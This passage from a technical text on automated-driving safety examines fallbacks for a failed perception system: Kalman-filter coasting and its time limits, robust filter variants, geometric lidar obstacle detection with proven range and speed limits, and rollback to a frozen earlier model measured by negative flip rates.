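A learned motion model improves predictions only modestly. Mercat and colleagues replaced the constant-velocity assumption with a recurrent network that predicts how the vehicle's acceleration will change. The error at 5 s fell by 11%, and the share of misses stayed at 71%. Both methods use only the vehicle's own past motion, which contains little information about what its driver will do several seconds later. Mohammed, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking the Unseen* that learned predictors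 also get worse when the prediction extends beyond the patterns in their training data.

Predicting several paths helped more. With six constant-velocity paths at different speeds, the share of cases in which every path missed by more than 2 m at 5 s fell from 71% to 30%. A planner that relies on this must keep clear of all six paths, a milder form of the caution a reachable set requires.

These are motorway figures. Mercat and colleagues found that changes of speed mattered much more than sideways manoeuvres in their data. People turn and stop more often on a town street with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, so the figures are probably optimistic for the example car.

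### Adding acceleration to the model

Estimating each object's acceleration and carrying it forward can make predictions worse when the history is short or noisy, even though the braking example makes it seem an obvious improvement. *LaWM* (Xiao and Ghaffari, 2026) compared classical predictors on 554 real video clips of moving objects, including swinging, sliding and falling ones. Each predictor received six frames and predicted the next ten. The errors are relative to the spread of positions in the training data.

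| Predictor | Mean error | Clips with an error above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last position held | 0.616 | 17.1% |
| Constant velocity | 0.449 | 9.7% |
| Kalman filter, constant velocity | 0.446 | 8.8% |
| Constant acceleration | 0.744 | 22.0% |
| Kalman filter, constant acceleration | 0.720 | 20.2% |
| LaWM, a learned physical model | 0.368 | 5.7% |

Both constant-acceleration models did worse than assuming that the object had stopped moving. Xiao and Ghaffari suggest that an acceleration estimated from six noisy frames amplifies the tracking noise. The arithmetic supports this, since an error of 1 m/s² in acceleration becomes a position error of 12.5 m after 5 s, while an error of 0.3 m/s in velocity becomes 1.5 m. The clips do not show traffic, and a car tracker usually has a longer history, so the result is a reason for caution with short histories but does not establish how the models would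 rank for driving.

A flight test shows the same problem over longer gaps. In *Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking*, Khosravi, Basiri and Ventura (2026) used lidar on one drone to track another that was manoeuvring freely. During gaps in the measurements, a constant-acceleration Kalman filter with fixed settings extrapolated the last acceleration and ended up as much as 50 m from the target. Its root-mean-square error over the flight was 13.0 m. A second version used the same motion model but adjusted its noise settings during the flight and, after a set number of missed measurements, restarted the track from the next valid detection. Its error was 2.8 m. The second version included both changes, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The restart also depends on a new detection, which a pure predictor never receives.

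### A bad starting point

A coasted track can be wrong from the start. In one common case, the detector's box around the visible part of a person suddenly shrinks as they disappear behind something. The filter treats the change as motion, and the resulting velocity error accumulates while the person is hidden. *OccluTrack*, a 2023 method for tracking pedestrians, suppresses such abnormal motion before it enters the filter.

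Even without such a fault, the velocity estimate is sensitive to small position errors, because the filter infers velocity from small differences between positions. In one set of pedestrian videos examined by Cao and colleagues, people moved an average of only 1.93 pixels sideways between frames, so a one-pixel error greatly changes the apparent speed. They argue that ten missed frames can shift the estimate by as much as a pedestrian's size. That seems high, since their formula gives a standard deviation of about 14 pixels for a person about 50 pixels wide. But the error grows in direct proportion to the number of missed frames, so a longer gap would produce such a shift.

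When a primary perception system fails, its last outputs before the monitor reacts are the most likely to be wrong. An engineer can therefore store the filter's recent states and start the predictor from one recorded before the failure probably began. If the monitor takes 0.3 s to react, the predictor starts from a state at least 0.3 s old and has to extrapolate that much further.

### Checking the uncertainty

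While measurements are still arriving, the system can check whether the filter's uncertainty is realistic. The standard test uses the normalised innovation squared, or NIS, which is *e*²/*S* in one dimension and **e**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**e** for a measurement with *m* components. If the model is right, NIS follows a chi-square distribution with *m* degrees of freedom, whose mean is *m*. NIS needs only the measurements, so a car can calculate it on the road. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) contrasts it with a similar measure of the error in the estimated state, which requires the true state and so works only in simulations and tests with an external reference.

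An average NIS well above *m* means the filter underestimates its uncertainty or is biased, and an average well below *m* means it overestimates its uncertainty, as *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains. Single values vary widely, so *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages them over a moving window. For two-dimensional positions and a window of ten measurements, a correct filter's average exceeds 3.14 only 5% of the time.

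Most trackers distort this test by gating, which means they discard any measurement too far from the prediction and calculate NIS from the rest. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that for a two-dimensional measurement and a gate that accepts 95% of valid measurements, the expected average is 1.685 instead of 2. If two candidates pass the gate and the tracker picks the nearer one, the average falls to 0.91. An overconfident filter can therefore pass the test. In the paper's simulation, automatically tuning the noise settings to bring the average back to 2 left the measurement variance about 20% too low. Dividing each NIS value by a known correction factor, 0.842 for that 95% gate, removes most of the bias.

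A car could use this check to decide which tracks to coast, since a track with a high NIS over its last second is a poor starting point. But NIS requires an innovation, so the check is unavailable once measurements stop, and the predictor then can't detect that the car ahead has braked.

### Robust variants

Many versions of the Kalman filter tolerate violated assumptions. They fall into two groups, depending on whether they handle abnormal measurements or abnormal motion.

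A Huber update reduces the influence of suspicious measurements. Let *r* be the size of the innovation in standard deviations and δ a threshold. The measurement receives a weight *w*:

*w* = 1 if *r* ≤ δ

*w* = δ/*r* if *r* > δ

With δ = 2, a measurement ten standard deviations from the prediction gets a fifth of its normal weight. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an update that reduces the weight of outlying measurements in this way, for a racing car that estimates its own position. The update is meant to handle reflected satellite signals, partly blocked lidar, sparse radar returns and brief modelling errors.

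Other filters replace the Gaussian distribution of measurement errors with a Student-t distribution, which gives large errors a much higher probability. In a simulated example in *Robust Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing Using Student's t Distribution* (2017), a single outlier pulled an ordinary Kalman filter so far off that its estimated uncertainty no longer covered the true state well. The Student-t filter widened its uncertainty after the same outlier, which it could do because its variance, unlike the ordinary filter's, depends on the measured value. *Fixed-structure Gaussian Mixture Filtering with Robust Measurement Updates under Outliers* (2026) applies the Student-t distribution only to the measurement channels that produce outliers and keeps the Gaussian for the others.

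A Student-t distribution makes an estimator respond less to surprising measurements when it models the measurement noise, but more when it models the process noise, which is the random variation in the motion. *Robust and Trend-following Kalman Smoothers using Student's t* (Aravkin, Burke and Pillonetto, 2010) presents an estimator of each kind. The first withstood data in which half or more of the measurements were outliers, and the second followed sudden changes in the motion. Both are smoothers, which also use measurements from after the moment they estimate, so a car could not run them in that form in real time.

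Protecting the tracker against bad measurements can do harm when the motion model is at fault. Suppose the car ahead has braked for 2 s without being seen, and a second sensor then measures its position correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The innovation is −12 m and NIS is about 88. A gate that accepts 99.7% of valid measurements would reject anything above about 9, so the tracker would discard the correct measurement. A Huber update with δ = 2 would keep it but give it about a fifth of its normal weight. The tracker needs a second or third measurement to tell whether the sensor or the motion model is at fault. *Variational Robust Kalman Filters* (2025) uses a probabilistic switching rule for a related problem, in which outliers occur while the general noise level is also changing.

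An interacting multiple model filter, or IMM, runs several motion models side by side, typically constant velocity, constant acceleration and a steady turn, and weights them by how well each fits the latest measurements. In *DIMM*, Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared an IMM with a plain Kalman filter. On simulated paths that mixed several kinds of motion, the IMM reduced the mean squared error from 2.75 to 2.03. It gave no improvement on simulated drone flights and failed numerically on driving data. Zha and colleagues also warn that the weights become unreliable when measurements are often missing or their noise isn't Gaussian, and a failing perception system is likely to produce both conditions.

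| Variant | Fault it handles | After the measurements stop |
|---|---|---|
| Huber update | Occasional bad measurements | Starts from a cleaner state |
| Student-t measurement noise | Bad measurements, even frequent ones | Starts from a cleaner state |
| Student-t process noise | Sudden braking or swerving, once measured | Cannot detect a new change |
| Interacting multiple models | Changes between cruising, braking and turning | Receives no new evidence for its weights |
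| Adaptive noise settings | Changing sensor quality or agility | Keeps its last settings |

An IMM can help if the car ahead had already begun to brake before the failure, because its predictions would then include the braking. If the car starts braking after the failure, none of these variants responds. They improve a Kalman filter that has a second source of measurements but do little for a predictor without one.

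### Objects that never appear

All the errors described so far concern objects on the list. The pedestrian behind the parked van is not on it, and even a perfect motion model can't add that person without a detection. The predictor keeps reporting an empty lane while the pedestrian walks into it. No setting corrects this, because the predictor has no variance for an object it isn't tracking.

Reachable sets partly address this problem. The planner can assume that every hidden area contains an object, instead of tracking a known one. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) represents a possible hidden obstacle by ranges of position and speed, calculates everywhere it could go and plans around those areas. In three simulated intersection scenarios, its planner avoided every collision and still made reasonable progress, but somewhat reduced comfort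 and traffic flow. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) divides the hidden area into grid cells and expands the occupied cells at each step, which keeps the calculation fast.

Those planners rely on working sensors to keep confirming that the visible part of the road is clear. After a total loss of perception, that confirmation stops, and the set of positions where an obstacle could be spreads from every hidden area into the street. If a pedestrian could be 1.5 m from the car's path and walking toward it at 1.5 m/s, the set reaches the path after 1 s. In a street lined with parked vans, it soon blocks the lane in many places. That is a good reason to brake hard, but the set doesn't show whether anyone is there or where the car should steer.

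### When to stop trusting a coasted track

Tracking programs usually limit how long a track can continue on predictions alone. *Extracting the fundamental diagram from aerial footage* (2020), which follows vehicles filmed from above, discards a predicted track after a set period without a matching detection, because long predictions drift too far from reality. Dendorfer, Yugay and colleagues (2022), in *Quo Vadis*, also remove a prediction when its position should be visible but no object is there. They found that the best camera trackers of the time recovered about half of the people hidden for up to one second, but fewer than a tenth of those hidden for more than three seconds.

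A car can't use such limits unchanged. A tracking program deletes an old track to avoid confusing two people, but a planner would then treat that person's location as empty road. The visibility check also needs a working detector. The usual driving datasets contain too few long gaps to set an age limit. Dendorfer and colleagues found gaps of more than 2 s in 4% of the tracks in KITTI and 0.6% in BDD100K.

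A better limit comes from the requirement. Let *E* be the largest error the planner can tolerate, σₚ and σᵥ the standard deviations of position and velocity at the last trusted measurement, and *a* the hardest braking or swerving the object is capable of. The planner may use the coasted position as long as:

2σₚ + 2σᵥ·*T* + ½·*a*·*T*² ≤ *E*

The time *T* runs from the last trusted measurement, not from the moment the monitor reacts. With the starting values used above and *a* = 8 m/s², the limits are short:

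| Tolerable error *E* | Longest coasting time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.10 s |
| 1 m | 0.32 s |
| 2 m | 0.56 s |
| 5 m | 1.00 s |

When the time runs out, the planner should keep the object but replace its single position with a reachable set, which grows until a new measurement arrives. Fixed objects such as walls and kerbs can stay on the list longer, because their error comes only from the car's estimate of its own motion. The planner should treat a parked car as a moving object if someone might drive it away.

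The list can omit road users even when its tracks are accurate, which sets a second limit. The planner should stop treating the lane as clear once an unseen road user could have reached it, which takes 1 s in the example. The predictor can stand in for perception only until the earlier of the two limits. Both are well short of the time the example car needs to stop, which is 2.9 s for the hardest stop considered and 5.4 s for the gentler one. But the predictor can cover the 0.4 s it takes to detect the failure and switch to a source of live measurements, if the planner allows for an error of about 1.3 m.

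## Geometric obstacle detection as a fallback with proven limits

A Kalman predictor becomes unreliable well before the example car can stop, so the car then needs fresh measurements, which a geometric detector can supply. The detector processes each lidar scan separately, usually ten per second, so it doesn't depend on the primary system's last object list. Engineers can also calculate in advance which obstacles it will detect and at what distance, which is not yet practical for a large neural detector.

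Such a detector can be very simple. Nesti and colleagues designed one for a small rover. The detector discards every lidar point above the rover's height of 0.5 m and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45° to each side. A car in a town street needs more detail, since it must distinguish obstacles in its lane from those on the pavement.

### From laser returns to obstacles

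*Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*, by Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss, describes an algorithm now known as Depth Clustering. It is designed for a rotating lidar with a vertical stack of lasers, often 16, 32 or 64. The algorithm stores the measured distances as an image, with one row per laser and one column per direction. Neighbouring points in the image come from neighbouring beams, so the algorithm doesn't have to search a 3D point cloud for nearby points.

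The first step removes the ground. Take two returns from adjacent lasers in the same column, at distances *R*₁ and *R*₂, whose beams point ξ₁ and ξ₂ below the horizontal. The line joining the two points slopes at an angle α:

α = atan2(|*R*₁ sin ξ₁ − *R*₂ sin ξ₂|, |*R*₁ cos ξ₁ − *R*₂ cos ξ₂|)

On a flat road α is close to 0°, and on an upright surface it is close to 90°. The algorithm smooths these angles to suppress faulty readings. Then it starts from the lowest row, which should be road, and extends the label "ground" to neighbouring points as long as α changes by less than 5°. Bansal and colleagues analyse a simpler version for Perception Simplex. It goes up each column from the road until α changes by more than 10°, then labels that point and everything above it as an obstacle.

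Suppose the lidar is 2 m above the road, three of its beams point 6°, 5° and 4° downwards, and a thin box 0.4 m tall stands 20 m away. The 6° beam hits the road at 19 m and the 5° beam hits the box 0.25 m above the road. The line between these points slopes at 14°, so the algorithm detects the box. If the box is 22 m away, the 5° beam hits it only 0.08 m above the road, the slope is less than 2°, and the 4° beam passes over the top, so the algorithm classifies the box as road. The 4° beam would also hit a box 0.5 m tall at that distance, and the algorithm would detect it from the 90° slope between the two points on the box.

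The second step groups the remaining points into objects. For two neighbouring returns at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂, where *d*₁ is the longer and the beams are ψ apart, the algorithm calculates:

β = atan2(*d*₂ sin ψ, *d*₁ − *d*₂ cos ψ)

This angle is large when the points are at similar distances and small when one is much farther away than the other. The algorithm joins two points if β is above 10°. With beams 0.2° apart, it merges a person 18 m away with a van behind them if the van is less than 0.36 m farther away. It may also split a long wall that runs nearly parallel to the beams into several pieces. Neither error matters much for avoiding collisions, as long as the points still count as obstacles.

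Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss's program took about 13 ms on one core of a laptop processor to process a scan from a 64-beam lidar. The grouping step took about a thousand times as long with a standard method that groups points by their distance in three dimensions.

### Why the detector can ignore classes

Bansal and colleagues examined four fatal crashes under automated control that have public investigation reports. In three of them, the system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the system ignored a pedestrian because its classification of that person changed. Checking for obstacles regardless of their class addresses all four errors, although these errors did not necessarily cause the crashes.

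The formal argument for ignoring classes is short. Let *x* be the car's position at some moment and *O*₁ to *O*ₘ the areas that the obstacles occupy at that moment. To avoid a collision, the car must be outside every one of these areas, which is the same as being outside their union:

*x* ∉ *O*₁ and … and *x* ∉ *O*ₘ ⇔ *x* ∉ *O*₁ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ

A planner can therefore use the union of the obstacles to check whether a path is free of collisions, without identifying the obstacles or separating them from each other.

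The argument is complete for stationary obstacles but weaker for moving ones, because the planner then needs the areas they will occupy. A child and a bollard may produce similar clusters of points, but only the child can run into the road. The argument also treats all collisions as equally bad, which is acceptable when the car can only brake but not when it has to choose which of two obstacles to swerve into.

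### The smallest obstacle the detector must find

Bansal and colleagues prove when the ground-removal step will detect an upright obstacle on flat ground. If at least two beams hit the obstacle, the slope between those points is 90°. Going up the column, the slope then rises from 0° on the road to 90° on the obstacle in at most two changes, so at least one change is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if the slope from the road to that point exceeds the threshold.

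The minimum detectable height therefore rises with distance in uneven steps, as the box example shows. To get a usable limit, Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above all the steps. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *h* at distance *x* if:

*h* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the lidar, its mounting height and the threshold. Further results cover leaning obstacles, bodies raised off the ground, changes in road slope and small errors in measured distance. For the roof lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, the steps stay below 0.5 m out to the sensor's 75 m range.

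The proof rests on three conditions, which a town street can violate:

| Condition | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every beam that hits a solid surface within range returns a usable signal | Fog, rain, dust and smoke, or very absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces |
| The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it | At 20.5 m, anything narrower than 5 cm for the Waymo lidar, or 36 cm for the coarser lidar in Bansal and colleagues' simulations |
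| At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle | Within 6.7 m of the Waymo roof lidar, where the car needs other, lower sensors |

The second condition matters for the pedestrian because someone crossing the road is side-on to the car and may be only about 30 cm wide. The coarser lidar could miss them at that distance.

The proof also covers only ground removal. A complete detector then filters out noise and draws boxes around clusters, and a filter that deletes small clusters could delete a real obstacle. An assessor needs separate evidence for those later steps.

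### When the car brakes

Perception Simplex runs the geometric detector continuously alongside the primary one. Whenever either detector's list of obstacles changes, it searches the geometric detector's list for obstacles the primary has missed. For each one, it checks whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop, and brakes if they could.

Under this rule, a single missed obstacle is enough to trigger braking, so the system doesn't need a separate monitor to detect that the primary has failed as a whole. The rule still works if the primary's list is empty. However, it corrects only missed obstacles. If the primary detects a deer and the planner drives into it anyway, Perception Simplex doesn't intervene, because hitting the deer might be better than swerving into another car, and the geometric detector cannot determine which is worse.

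The guarantee also requires a speed limit. Let *D* be the distance at which the detector is certain to find the smallest relevant obstacle, less a safety margin. Let *L* be the longest delay before braking starts and *a* the deceleration. Setting the car's stopping distance, including the delay, equal to *D* and solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

If the car stays below this speed and the conditions of the proof hold, it will stop before any stationary obstacle of the required height that the primary misses. The proof also covers obstacles moving away, such as the cyclist ahead, because even a cyclist who stops suddenly will be no closer than where the detector first found them. It does not cover the pedestrian, who could step out from behind the van too close for the car to stop.

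### Tests on recorded and simulated driving

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes, chosen at random from the 202 in the Waymo dataset's validation set. They counted an obstacle as detected if the detector covered at least 75% of its width and overestimated its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5%.

| Step | Objects |
|---|---|
| All labelled objects except road signs | 98,224 |
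| Not too close for the roof lidar | 93,030 |
| Posing a collision risk | 7,565 |
| Matched automatically | 7,402 |
| Unmatched: label larger than the real object or out of place | 153 |
| Unmatched: detector split one vehicle into several boxes | 10 |
| Missed | 0 |

The automatic comparison alone gives a detection rate of 97.8%. The claim of no misses depends on the researchers' own inspection of the other 163 cases. Their explanations are plausible, but the evidence would be stronger if an independent reviewer who didn't know which result supported the method inspected those cases.

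The 7,565 objects are also far from independent, because the same vehicle appears in many consecutive frames. All ten split boxes came from one vehicle. If each scene counts as a single trial, no misses in 16 scenes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as about one scene in six.

The Waymo test was also more lenient than the sample requirement for the gentler stop, so a detector could pass the test and still fail the requirement. The requirement allowed the distance to be overestimated by at most 0.5 m. The test allowed 10 cm plus 5% of the distance, which exceeds 0.5 m beyond 8 m and reaches 2.3 m at 44 m.

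The second test consisted of 2,400 simulated runs with Apollo 5.0, an open-source driving system. A car approached a stationary vehicle at one of eight speeds from 5 to 40 m/s, starting 10 to 100 m away. In some runs, the researchers deleted the vehicle from the primary system's object list so that only the geometric detector could find it. In others, the car braked as hard as possible from the start, which gave the best result braking could achieve.

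For a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, the formula gave a safe speed of 17.71 m/s. Below that speed, the runs with the deleted vehicle had the same outcomes as the ideal braking runs. Some still ended in collisions, because a car that starts at 15 m/s and 10 m from an obstacle can't stop in time, however well it detects the obstacle. Above the safe speed, relying on the detector led to more collisions than ideal braking.

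These results support the formula, but only for a narrow case. Only three of the eight speeds were below the limit, and the obstacle was always a stationary vehicle. The assumed delay of 0.01 s is also optimistic, because in the same study the detector took up to 38 ms and the decision rule up to 10 ms. With both maximum times, the safe speed falls to 17.4 m/s, and waiting up to 0.1 s for the next lidar scan lowers it to 16.7 m/s.

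### A speed limit before anything fails

The simulated speed limit implies a detection range of about 21.1 m for an obstacle 0.75 m tall, the height used for the back of a saloon car. With the same range, a longer delay or gentler braking lowers the safe speed:

| Deceleration | Delay | Safe speed with a 21.1 m range | Range needed at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s² | 0.01 s | 17.7 m/s | 15.2 m |
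| 6 m/s² | 0.15 s | 15.0 m/s | 21.0 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0.4 s | 13.7 m/s | 24.75 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.4 s | 10.1 m/s | 43.5 m |

With the delay of 0.4 s used so far, the example car may drive at only 13.7 m/s (49 km/h) instead of 15 m/s, even if it brakes at 6 m/s². This limit applies throughout every trip, even when the primary works perfectly, because if the primary misses an obstacle, the car gets no warning to slow down until the obstacle comes within the detector's range.

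An engineer can recover the lost speed by shortening the delay or using a better lidar. Cutting the delay to 0.15 s is just enough to allow 15 m/s. A sensor that detects every relevant obstacle at 75 m would allow 20 m/s even with gentle braking at 3 m/s², so it would not restrict a car in town. But the Waymo lidar achieves that range only in clear weather and only for obstacles at least 0.5 m tall, which is taller than a person lying in the road.

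Bad weather shortens a lidar's range and so lowers the safe speed. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that range is inversely proportional to how strongly the air weakens the beam, which would cut it to a tenth of its clear-air value in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. A range of 7.5 m would limit the car to 7.4 m/s, assuming it brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.4 s. The rule is probably too pessimistic for haze, because in clear air the spreading of the reflected light limits range much more than absorption does. An engineer needs measured ranges for each kind of weather.

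The version of Perception Simplex for air taxis shows how much the assumed deceleration matters. Bansal and colleagues estimated that an aircraft with two failed engines, a full load and a strong wind could slow its descent at only 1.34 m/s². In simulated landings under milder conditions, the controller measured an average available deceleration of 4.25 m/s². Using the measured value in the same speed formula cut the time to land from 100 m by 34%, and no simulated landing ended in a collision. If the example car measured its grip, its speed limit would range from 10.1 m/s with 3 m/s² of available braking to 13.7 m/s with 6 m/s². But a sudden loss of grip, such as on a patch of ice, would leave the car above the new limit until it slowed down.

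### False alarms and moving traffic

The proof limits missed obstacles but not false detections. Exhaust vapour, spray or a low branch can produce lidar returns that look like an obstacle, and Bansal and colleagues give no rate for these errors. A false detection during an emergency stop only makes the car brake harder, but a detector that runs all the time has many more chances to make the car brake unnecessarily. At ten scans a second, even one false alarm per million scans would cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving, and each stop would risk a rear-end collision.

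In their 2026 paper on Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the original design can make driving substantially worse even when the primary has no fault. They use lane boundaries from the primary to reduce unnecessary braking. The car brakes for an obstacle the primary missed in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those farther away.

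Their proof requires lane detection to be independent of obstacle detection. It explicitly rules out using any output that the primary's obstacle detector depends on, since one fault there could disable both the detector and the fallback. They treat the two outputs of their test network as independent, but an assessor should check whether the outputs share earlier layers, where an error could corrupt both. If the whole primary fails, the lane boundaries may be lost too. Lanes are also a poor guide to where pedestrians will go, since they can walk from the pavement into the car's lane.

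*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a new emergency-braking system designed to handle moving traffic. It uses a separate, low-mounted lidar and a small computer that can apply the brakes. The computer works out the area the car's body will sweep along its planned path and keeps only the lidar points inside it. In simulated turns with a stationary obstacle at the outer edge of the path, the system detected the obstacle every time and prevented every collision only when it used this curved corridor. With one of the two simpler shapes tested, it detected the obstacle too late, and with the other it often missed the obstacle.

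The system can locate a moving object before it can reliably estimate the object's velocity, so at first it can brake only if the object is in the corridor. Once it has tracked the object for long enough, it can also brake if its path and the car's are about to cross. It usually waits for several consecutive scans to give the same result, which reduces false alarms but delays braking. At ten scans a second, each extra scan adds 1.5 m to the example car's stopping distance. If an object is close and blocks enough of the corridor, the system brakes at once. Pan and colleagues tested these decisions in simulations of braking and crossing vehicles. The corridor comes from the main system's planned path, so the fallback must keep a valid path when the main system fails.

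In the earlier example, the pedestrian steps out about 20.5 m ahead of the car, just within the 21.1 m range. The example allows 0.2 s before harder braking, which is enough time for one new scan and the processing but not for three scans to agree.

### A complete design with an untested switch

The Connected Dependability Cage (Aslam et al., 2026) uses a geometric detector to replace the primary, not just to check it. Several neural networks process the scene, and one monitor excludes any network whose output on objects near the car differs from the majority's. A second monitor checks the camera images for unfamiliar scenes. When it finds one, the car switches to a separate processing path built on the geometric detector. The car could then continue with restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

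Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately, with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. The poster of a car made the networks disagree, and the person lying in the road triggered the alarm for unfamiliar scenes. Both times the car made an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the network on the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the alarm no longer sounded. But they say they had not yet validated the automatic switch to the geometric path, so the tests provide evidence for the monitors but not for driving on the fallback's output.

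The person lying in the road would be a good test of that path, because a body on the ground may fit neither the vehicle rectangle nor the pedestrian cylinder. If the detector discards clusters that fit no shape, it could lose the object that triggered the switch. It should therefore report every cluster as an obstacle and use the shapes only to add a class.

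## The frozen last-known-good model as a fallback

A geometric detector can report an obstacle in the road, but it can't read a traffic light or tell whether a stationary vehicle is parked or queuing. An earlier version of the learned model can do both, and the operator already has it, along with its test results and service record. But it resembles the model it replaces, so its value as a fallback depends on which failures the two versions share.

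### Previous release, offline original or small onboard model

The frozen model is usually the previous release. Its weights differ from the current release's, and its architecture and training data may differ too.

If the primary adapts while the car drives, the frozen model is the offline original it started from. The two may share almost all their parameters. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted six networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. In the largest, the method adjusted only about 30,000 of 132 million parameters. At four bytes each, the original values of those parameters take up about 120 kB, so the car needs very little extra memory to store them.

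Some machines use a remote service for perception and switch to a small onboard model when the connection fails. That model may never have been the primary, so it is "last-known-good" only if the operator has tested it in the role. This arrangement suits a slow delivery robot better than the example car, which travels 1.5 m during every 0.1 s of network delay.

### What the package must contain

The operator has to archive the old weights with everything else that shaped the model's inputs and outputs, and test it all as one package, because the weights alone do not restore the old behaviour.

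| Part | What to store | What a mismatch can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All parameters, including normalisation statistics | Different outputs from the same image |
| Preprocessing | The code that scales images and crops or combines lidar scans | An ordinary scene looks unfamiliar to the network |
| Calibration | The old format, filled with the sensors' current positions | A 1° error moves an object 40 m away by 0.7 m |
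| Thresholds | The confidence cut-offs chosen for that version | The system drops real pedestrians or reports false ones |
| Map | A version the model can read, with current road changes | The model looks for a lane or signal that has moved |
| Runtime | The compiled network, its libraries and its numerical precision | Slightly different or late outputs |
| Interface | Class list, units, time stamps and any embeddings | The tracker or planner misreads the results |

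A fallback meant to reproduce tested behaviour should use its stored normalisation statistics as well as its frozen weights. Many networks rescale their internal values using a mean and variance, and some adaptation methods recompute these from live images. The method in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) does this even for a model whose weights are kept fixed. The output of such a model for one image can depend on the other images in the batch.

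Calibration and map data should stay current even when the model is frozen. If a workshop replaced a camera last week, the old model needs the new camera's position, and its map should mark a road closed yesterday as closed.

Embeddings cause a harder problem because each training run arranges these learned numbers differently, so a planner trained on the new encoder generally can't use the old encoder's output. The operator can also archive the planner trained on the old encoder, or require every planner to accept a plain object list.

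A rollback in a depot is a software installation. The operator installs the whole package, checks that no file has changed, runs the model on a fixed set of recorded scenes and compares the results with those saved at approval. A difference larger than rounding error means some part of the package is missing or altered.

There is no time for any of this on the road, because even the gentler stop takes only 5.4 s. The frozen model must already be in memory, with processing time reserved for it, and must have passed the replay check when the car started. When the primary fails, the car switches to the whole package at once and turns adaptation off. It should treat the failed primary's tracks as possible obstacles until the frozen model's detections confirm or contradict them.

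### The case for keeping it

To pull over or continue slowly, a car may need information about object classes, intent, signs and traffic lights, which only the frozen model supplies. The frozen model also produces the same kind of output as the primary, so the planner can keep working in a way the operator has already tested.

A frozen model has a service record as evidence of its reliability, which a newly written fallback lacks. If a release has driven for 300,000 hours without a serious perception failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate of such failures is below about one per 100,000 hours. This bound holds only for similar roads, weather and sensors, and only if the operator would have noticed the failures.

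A rollback also removes some faults completely. If a release introduced an error, going back to the previous version removes it, even if nobody has found the cause. If online adaptation has damaged the parameters, restoring the original values undoes the damage.

### Which failures it can repair

| Failure of the primary | Does the frozen model repair it? |
|---|---|
| Dead sensor or old data | No, if it needs the same sensor |
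| Crash or late output | Only if the cause is in the newer software |
| Bad release | Yes, if the fault is newer than the stored version |
| Failed adaptation | Yes, but the car also loses any useful adaptation |
| Unfamiliar scene | Occasionally |

An older version built for fewer sensors might keep working when a newer sensor fails, but it is less likely to help with late output. If other programs have overloaded the processor, a second large network on the same processor will be late too, and running both versions all the time makes the overload more likely.

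Rolling back one version does not help if the earlier version makes the same error. The robotaxis that entered closed freeway lanes in November 2026 did so both before and after Waymo's software update, so returning to the earlier software would not have solved the problem.

### Measuring what a rollback recovers

A new model can be better on average and still fail on inputs that the old one handled. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of all *N* test samples that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong:

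NFR = (number of samples with old right and new wrong) / *N*

Conversely, positive flips are the old model's errors that the new model corrects. Some papers use a different denominator. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of samples the old model got right, which gives a higher rate for the same models.

Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The smaller network, which served as the old model, had an error rate of 30.24%. The larger one, the new model, had an error rate of 25.85%, and the negative flip rate was 4.89%. These three figures determine the whole table for 10,000 images:

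| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 6,487 | 489 | 6,976 |
| Old model wrong | 928 | 2,096 | 3,024 |
| Total | 7,415 | 2,585 | 10,000 |

Replacing the new model with the old one everywhere would correct errors on 489 images but introduce errors on 928 others. A perfect monitor would avoid the added errors by switching to the old model only when the new one was wrong. Even then, the old model would correct only 19% of the new model's 2,585 errors. If the two models' errors were independent, it would correct about 1,800, or 70%.

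Training an update to avoid negative flips makes the old version less useful as a fallback, because the two versions then share more of their mistakes. Yan and colleagues' method penalises the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, especially on samples the old one got right. It reduced the negative flip rate from 4.89% to 2.92% and raised the new model's error rate slightly, to 26.53%. At those rates, the old model would correct only 11% of the new one's errors.

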